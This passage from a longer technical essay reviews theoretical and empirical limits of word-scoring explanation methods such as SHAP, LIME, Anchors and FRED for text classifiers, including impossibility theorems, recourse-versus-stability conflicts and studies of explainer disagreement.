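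The bibliography dblp lists the work by Lopardo and colleagues only as a preprint, and nobody else appears to have published a test of FRED. Researchers have continued to evaluate the older methods. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024), for example, examines the faithfulness, stability and usefulness of SHAP, LIME and Anchors. An independent test of FRED would be most informative if it used long documents, explanations of equal length, and enough copies to estimate the drop for every set FRED reports.

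## What no word-scoring method can promise

More samples and a higher threshold would fix some of FRED's faults. Other limits apply to whole families of explainers, even when their scores are exact. Most theorems about these limits concern inputs that vary continuously, such as income or pixel brightness, so they don't automatically apply to words.

### What a score can tell the user

People often read a score as a prediction. If a feature's score is positive, they expect that raising the feature will raise the output, and if it is zero, that changing the feature will do nothing. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither inference is safe for any method that is complete and linear. Completeness is the efficiency axiom under another name. Linearity requires that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features,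 each feature's score depends only on its own function. In such a model, the two properties fix the score as

$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb E\big[f_j(X_j)\big],$$

where $x_j$ is the feature's actual value and $X_j$ a random value from some baseline data. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, as do the Owen values that the SHAP library uses for text. LIME's and FRED's scores are not complete and Anchors gives no scores, so the theorem does not cover them.

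The theorem treats the user as someone running a statistical test. Suppose the question is whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases slightly. The user sees only the scores and may answer by any rule, including one that involves flipping a coin. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models whose output rises, and sensitivity is the lowest among all models whose output falls. For every rule,

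$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip achieves 1/2 on both, and always answering "rises" achieves 1 and 0, so no rule based on the scores has a better guarantee than a rule that ignores them. "No better than random guessing" refers to this worst-case guarantee and does not imply that people who use the scores are wrong half the time on the models they train in practice.

The proof requires a class of models that can behave one way near the input and follow any straight lines further away, as moderately large ReLU networks can. Some of the baseline data must also lie outside the range the user asks about.

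Three models with one feature are enough to show the construction. Let the feature vary between −1 and 1, with all baseline values equally likely, and let the user's value be 0. Between −0.2 and 0.2, the first model's output equals the feature, the second's is always 0, and the third's is minus the feature. To the left of this range each output stays constant, and to the right it falls at a rate of 2.5. All three models return 0 at the user's value and −0.4 on average, so the feature's score is 0.4 in each, even though the first output is rising at the user's value, the second is flat and the third is falling. Changing the slope on the right can produce any other score.

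Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion requires further assumptions about the model.

The paper also gives an average-case result for models of the form $ax^n-x$, where $a$ is drawn from a normal distribution. It states that, at $x=1$, the score has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of these models. The proof assumes that the baseline averages zero, but the statement omits this assumption, and the result is false without it. For example, with $n=2$ and a baseline fixed at 0.8, which meets the stated conditions, the sign is wrong for only about 2% of the models.

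The experiments are better evidence about typical models. On five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The experiments did not include text.

### Whether this applies to words

The theorem does not apply directly to masked words, because its proof changes the model at values far from the user's, and a word that can only be present or masked has no such values. If the model is a sum of one contribution per word, a word's Shapley value under masking is exactly the drop in output from masking it, so the score fully answers the user's question.

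Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proof would work for discrete features with more than a few values. Text fits this description when an explainer replaces words instead of masking them. Suppose the last word of "food is good" is the only one that affects the output, and the baseline contains four equally common words for that position:

| Last word | Output of model A | Output of model B |
|---|---|---|
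| good | 1 | 1 |
| decent | 1 | 0 |
| slow | 0 | 1 |
| bland | 0 | 0 |

Both models average 1/2, so "good" gets a score of 1/2 in both. Replacing "good" with "decent" leaves model A's prediction unchanged but reverses model B's, and nobody can tell from the score which model they have.

Under masking, interactions between words can have the same effect. "Never" and "fails" have Shapley values of 0 both in the model that reads "never fails to impress" as positive and in a model that labels every text positive. Masking "never" changes the first model's prediction but not the second's. Any rule that guesses the effect of masking "never" from these scores must give the same answer for both models, so the inequality holds again. The conclusion therefore still holds for this question when words interact, although the published proof does not establish it.

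### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore advise deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model on inputs chosen to answer that question. For ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs can detect whether changing the features by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. The test never reports an effect that doesn't exist, and it finds a real one over 90% of the time. It assumes that the output cannot change faster than the input, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

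Text can make this easier, because many questions about words have a finite list of cases. Running the model once more shows whether masking "never" overturns the prediction. Checking every pair of words in a review with 35 distinct words takes 595 runs. The answers are exact and require no assumptions about the model, but they cover only the changes tested, and testing every possible rewording is infeasible.

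### Useful advice can't always be stable

Some users want advice more than an account of the model. For example, a person refused a loan may ask which changes would reverse the decision. Researchers call this recourse. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some continuous models, no explainer can produce scores that are both recourse sensitive and robust. Scores are recourse sensitive if they point towards a sufficient change whenever one is within the user's reach, and robust if they vary continuously with the input.

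The simplest example is a model whose output is $x^2$. Suppose the user can move $x$ by at most 1 and wants to raise the output by 0.5. Only moving left works when $x$ is below −0.25, and only moving right works when $x$ is above 0.25. Either direction works in between. The score must therefore be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. If it varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between, and a user following it there would make no change even though moving either way would work.

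The general theorem assumes that the user's satisfaction depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, and that some users are not yet satisfied but could be. It also requires a line of possible inputs longer than the distance the user can move. Text has no such line, so the theorem as stated does not apply to words.

A similar conflict can still arise between keeping an explanation stable under rewording and keeping it correct. Suppose a filter blocks a post, which is then changed through a series of small edits. At first, only deleting "idiot" would unblock it, but by the end only deleting "scam" would. An explanation that always names one effective deletion must switch words somewhere in the series. If it kept naming the same word throughout, its advice would be wrong for some versions.

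Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning all the useful changes as a set. If deleting either word works in the middle of the series, the explanation can go from "idiot" to both words and then to "scam", which is less abrupt. The conflict also disappears for simple models. If the inputs with the desired outcome form a convex region, as they do for a linear classifier, the nearest one changes continuously as the user's input changes. Where the two goals conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first, which seems right because stable advice that doesn't work is no use to the applicant.

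### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, all approximate the model with a simpler one. The methods differ in their neighbourhood, which is the set of changed inputs on which they approximate the model, and in how they measure the error. Let $d(f,\mathcal G)$ be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model in the class $\mathcal G$ can achieve over all inputs. The paper proves that, however well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$.

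By definition, every simple model has an error of at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$ on some input, so choosing a neighbourhood that contains that input proves the theorem. Unlike the previous two theorems, this one applies to masked text without adjustment.

For "food is very good" and the model that needs both "very" and "good", three reasonable linear explanations make these errors:

| Explanation | Intercept | Score of each word | Error, both present | Error, one present | Error, neither present |
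|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one word | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Regression, words masked with probability 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The first explanation is exact for small edits but useless when both words are removed. The Shapley values are exact for the full text and the empty one. The regression has the smallest worst-case error, and no linear explanation can get that error below 1/4. Which of the three is best depends on which edits one cares about.

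The limit disappears when the model belongs to the simple class, because $d(f,\mathcal G)$ is then zero. Enlarging the class can also remove it, which is the idea behind SPEX. For this model, adding a single term for "very" and "good" together gives an exact explanation.

Han and colleagues confirmed on two tabular datasets that which explanation method scores best depends largely on how the test changes the input. Five methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, did best when the test set features to zero. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best when the test added random noise. LIME's lead on comprehensiveness in *ERASER* fits this pattern.

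### How much explainers disagree on text

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared explanations of DistilBERT and a BiLSTM, an older network that reads text in both directions. They used two sets of film reviews and three tasks that involve comparing pairs of sentences. For each task they trained three copies of each model and explained 500 predictions per copy. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 on average for unrelated ones.

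| Task | LIME and Integrated Gradients, DistilBERT | LIME and Integrated Gradients, BiLSTM | Two versions of SHAP, DistilBERT | Two versions of SHAP, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| SST-2 reviews | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| MNLI pairs | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Quora pairs | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| SNLI pairs | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

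If there are no ties, two explainers with a tau of 0.11 put about 55% of word pairs in the same order, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. At a tau of 0.65, they put about 83% in the same order.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found similar disagreement for an LSTM that sorts news by topic. They compared six explainers on the top 11 words, a quarter of the average text. For most pairs of explainers, fewer than 10% of these words appeared in both lists at the same rank. This measure is very strict, since two lists that share ten of the eleven words have zero agreement if one puts an extra word first and moves the rest down a place. Rank correlations were higher, at 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP.

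Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they often saw explanations that disagreed with each other. In a separate study with a model that predicts re-offending, participants in 86% of responses either resolved disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve them.

### Error or different questions?

Han and colleagues attribute such disagreement to explainers using different neighbourhoods and measures of error. If so, two explainers can disagree and both be right, as in the table of three linear explanations. The BiLSTM results are at least consistent with this view. All these methods should give similar scores when a model is close to a sum of word contributions, and the BiLSTM, a simpler network, may be closer to such a sum than DistilBERT.

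Neely and colleagues add that low correlation can exaggerate how much the methods disagree. For one film review, almost all their methods highlighted "technically", yet the average tau was 0.01. Most words in a text hardly matter, so the order in which methods rank them is largely noise. Neely and colleagues also doubt that there is a single ideal ranking to judge the others by.

Differences in what the methods measure can't explain all of their disagreement. The two versions of SHAP in the table are both meant to approximate Shapley values, yet their tau on DistilBERT is never above 0.18. Unless the low agreement comes almost entirely from unimportant words, at least one version approximates those values badly. LIME used only 1,000 samples for reviews of up to 240 tokens, so sampling error probably lowered its agreement too.

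Two explanation methods may disagree because they measure different things or because one summarises the model poorly. Testing each explanation on fresh perturbed copies of the text from its own neighbourhood can partly separate these causes. If LIME's regression predicts the model's outputs there and the other method passes its corresponding test, the two are probably measuring different things. If a method fails its own test, its scores are a poor summary of the model, regardless of the other method's scores. Neely and colleagues instead recommend checking whether explanations match human intuition for the task, which would favour plausible explanations over faithful ones.

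*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different explainers agree. This could help if it makes the model simpler near each input. But agreement alone is weak evidence that the explanations are correct, since explainers that make the same mistake will also agree.

### Newer limits

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025, revised November 2026) ask what a user learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. They start with all the models the user considers possible and keep those that give the prediction being explained. They call the explanation informative if it narrows down how the remaining models could behave on some random sample of inputs.

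For decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP scores and anchors with a precision below 1 are provably uninformative. A deep tree can match any finite set of outputs using tiny regions, and its outputs elsewhere can be chosen to produce the required explanation. Explaining more predictions does not help, as long as their number is finite and the anchors do not overlap. Both methods become informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth, and anchors with a precision of exactly 1 are informative even without a known limit.

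The definition is strict. When an anchor has a precision of 0.97, 97% of random copies keep the prediction. Knowing this is useful, even though it doesn't rule out any behaviour on a finite sample with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on high probability to future work.

Their theorems cover tabular data, and they leave text to later research. A similar argument for explainers that use placeholders is simple. Suppose two models give the same output for one document but differ on other real documents, and the second model is then changed to match the first on every masked copy of that document. LIME, SHAP, Anchors and FRED will have the same targets for both models, but the second model's outputs on real documents won't have changed, because real documents contain no placeholders. Even an anchor with a precision of 1 under masking therefore guarantees nothing about other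 real texts, unless one assumes that the model treats masked and real text alike.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated, and includes a proof checked by computer in Lean. The result relies on the Rashomon property, which means that equally good models can use different features. In the newsgroup data, one classifier might rely on "Posting" and another on "Host" if the two words usually occur together. A single ranking that puts one word above the other can't be faithful to both classifiers. This problem is unavoidable for someone who wants to know which word matters "in the data", but not for someone who wants to explain one particular classifier.

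### What defenders can still claim

These theorems still allow guarantees for restricted models. LIME's target ranks the right words first for a rule that requires several words, and Shapley values behave well for yes-or-no models whose output never falls when a word is added. Günther and colleagues show why such restrictions help, but the user has to know that the model satisfies them, and nobody can currently supply a useful restriction for a large language model.

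A more widely available defence is to treat explanations as suggestions. Günther and colleagues accept them as a useful heuristic for exploring data and debugging code, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats them as signals to use alongside other checks. When LIME highlighted "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, a developer could have deleted that word from several hundred other posts and counted how many predictions changed. The result would not depend on whether LIME's scores were correct, as long as those posts had not been used to choose the word. But this method only checks words that someone thinks to test.
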